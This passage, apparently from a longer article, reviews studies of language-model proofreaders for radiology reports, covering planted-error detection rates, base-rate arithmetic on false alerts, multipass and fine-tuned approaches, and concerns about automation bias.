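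Such a program can detect when the findings mention a left-sided fracture and the impression a right-sided one, or when a recommendation doesn't fit the findings. It could have caught the draft that described preserved joint spaces in both knees and then slight narrowing in the next sentence. It could also flag the word "unchanged" in a report that lists no earlier examination.

Even a perfect proofreader who couldn't see the images would pass the draft for the invented knee MRI. Its three wrong statements don't contradict one another, and nothing in the text shows that a sprain was left out.

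In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, Akinci D’Antonoli, Adams and colleagues (2026) tested two general-purpose models on errors of this kind. They took 256 real CT, MRI and X-ray reports and made four versions of each, with one planted error per version. The models had to say whether a report contained an error and, if so, which type. GPT-4.1 flagged 66.5% of the 1,024 reports and Llama 3.3 flagged 54.0%. The table shows GPT-4.1's detection rates. Llama's were lower in every cell.

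| Planted error | Example | CT | MRI | X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong anatomical location | A lesion in the right frontal lobe moved to the left | 81.7% | 49.0% | 79.2% |
| Physically impossible finding | "Metal calcifications" in the brain | 46.2% | 33.7% | 47.9% |
| Inconsistent diagnosis | Cancer described as progressive instead of stable | 88.5% | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| Inappropriate recommendation | An urgent CT scan after a normal chest X-ray | 72.1% | 79.8% | 85.4% |

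The models were worst at detecting impossible findings, which a radiologist would recognise at once. Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues attribute this to text that sounds plausible but makes no medical sense, and AI drafts are usually fluent. Some missed location errors may have been unavoidable, because nobody could detect a swapped side from the text if the report mentions the side of the lesion only once.

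The test probably understates what proofreading models can now do, because both models are older than the current ones and the researchers used a plain instruction without examples or medical context. But the test was also too easy in one way, since every report contained an error and a program that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The detection rates therefore don't measure false alarms, which are the main obstacle in practice.

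### Why most alerts are false

Errors that are visible in the text are rare in signed reports, so even a fairly accurate proofreader produces mostly false alarms. The share of alerts that are real is

share real = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

where p is the share of reports that contain such an error. The table applies this to 1,000 reports and an invented proofreader that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 10% of clean reports.

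| | 1% of reports have an error | 30% of reports have an error |
|---|---|---|
| Reports with an error | 10 | 300 |
| Errors flagged | 8 | 240 |
| Clean reports flagged | 99 | 70 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 7% | 77% |

In the left-hand column, a radiologist would dismiss about twelve false alerts for every real one, and might soon start dismissing every alert. The right-hand column resembles many published tests, in which researchers plant errors in a large share of the reports. It could also describe a proofreader that runs on unedited AI drafts, but only if the errors in those drafts are visible in the text, and many are not.

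*Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model* (2026) compares three versions of a language-model proofreader on 1,000 real reports without planted errors. The first version finds and verifies errors in a single step. The second does the same after removing everything except the findings and impression. The third also removes that text, then has the model list possible errors and re-examine each one in a separate step.

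The single-step version raised 179 false alerts and found 12 real errors, so 6.3% of its alerts were correct. The full version raised 74 false alerts and found 14 real errors, so 15.9% were correct. If a radiologist needs a minute to check each alert, finding one real error would take about 16 minutes with the single-step version and 6 with the full one.

Many of the false alerts came from reading the reports too literally. For example, one report described the heart and great vessels as normal in its chest section and a compressed large vein in its abdominal section. The two simpler versions flagged this as a contradiction, but the full version correctly did not. Most of the remaining false alerts involved harmless rewording or discrepancies that the text did not support. The researchers reviewed only the reports that a proofreader had flagged, so the number of errors that all three versions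 missed is unknown.

Training a model to proofread reports also helps. RSNA's *Generative LLMs as Automatic Proofreaders of Radiology Reports* describes a 2025 study in which Yifan Peng's team at Weill Cornell Medicine trained a Llama model on pairs of chest X-ray reports, one with errors and one without. The four types of error included swapping left and right and missing or adding a "no". Training raised the model's F1 score from 0.538 to 0.780, compared with 0.683 for GPT-4.

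The team then ran the trained model and GPT-4 on 55,339 real reports and kept only the 606 that both flagged for the same type of error. Two radiologists checked 200 of these. Both confirmed the error in 99 reports (49.5%) and only one did in another 64, so at least one confirmed it in 163 (81.5%). Requiring two models to agree produced far fewer false alarms than the multipass system did, though the reports and error types differed. It must also have discarded real errors that only one model flagged.

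Both studies used past reports that were already finished, so no radiologist changed a report before signing because of an alert. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, an October 2026 review for sonographers, similarly treats tests with planted errors as benchmarks, not as evidence of fewer errors in live reporting. A proofreader could even increase automation bias if radiologists took the absence of an alert to mean that somebody had checked the images.
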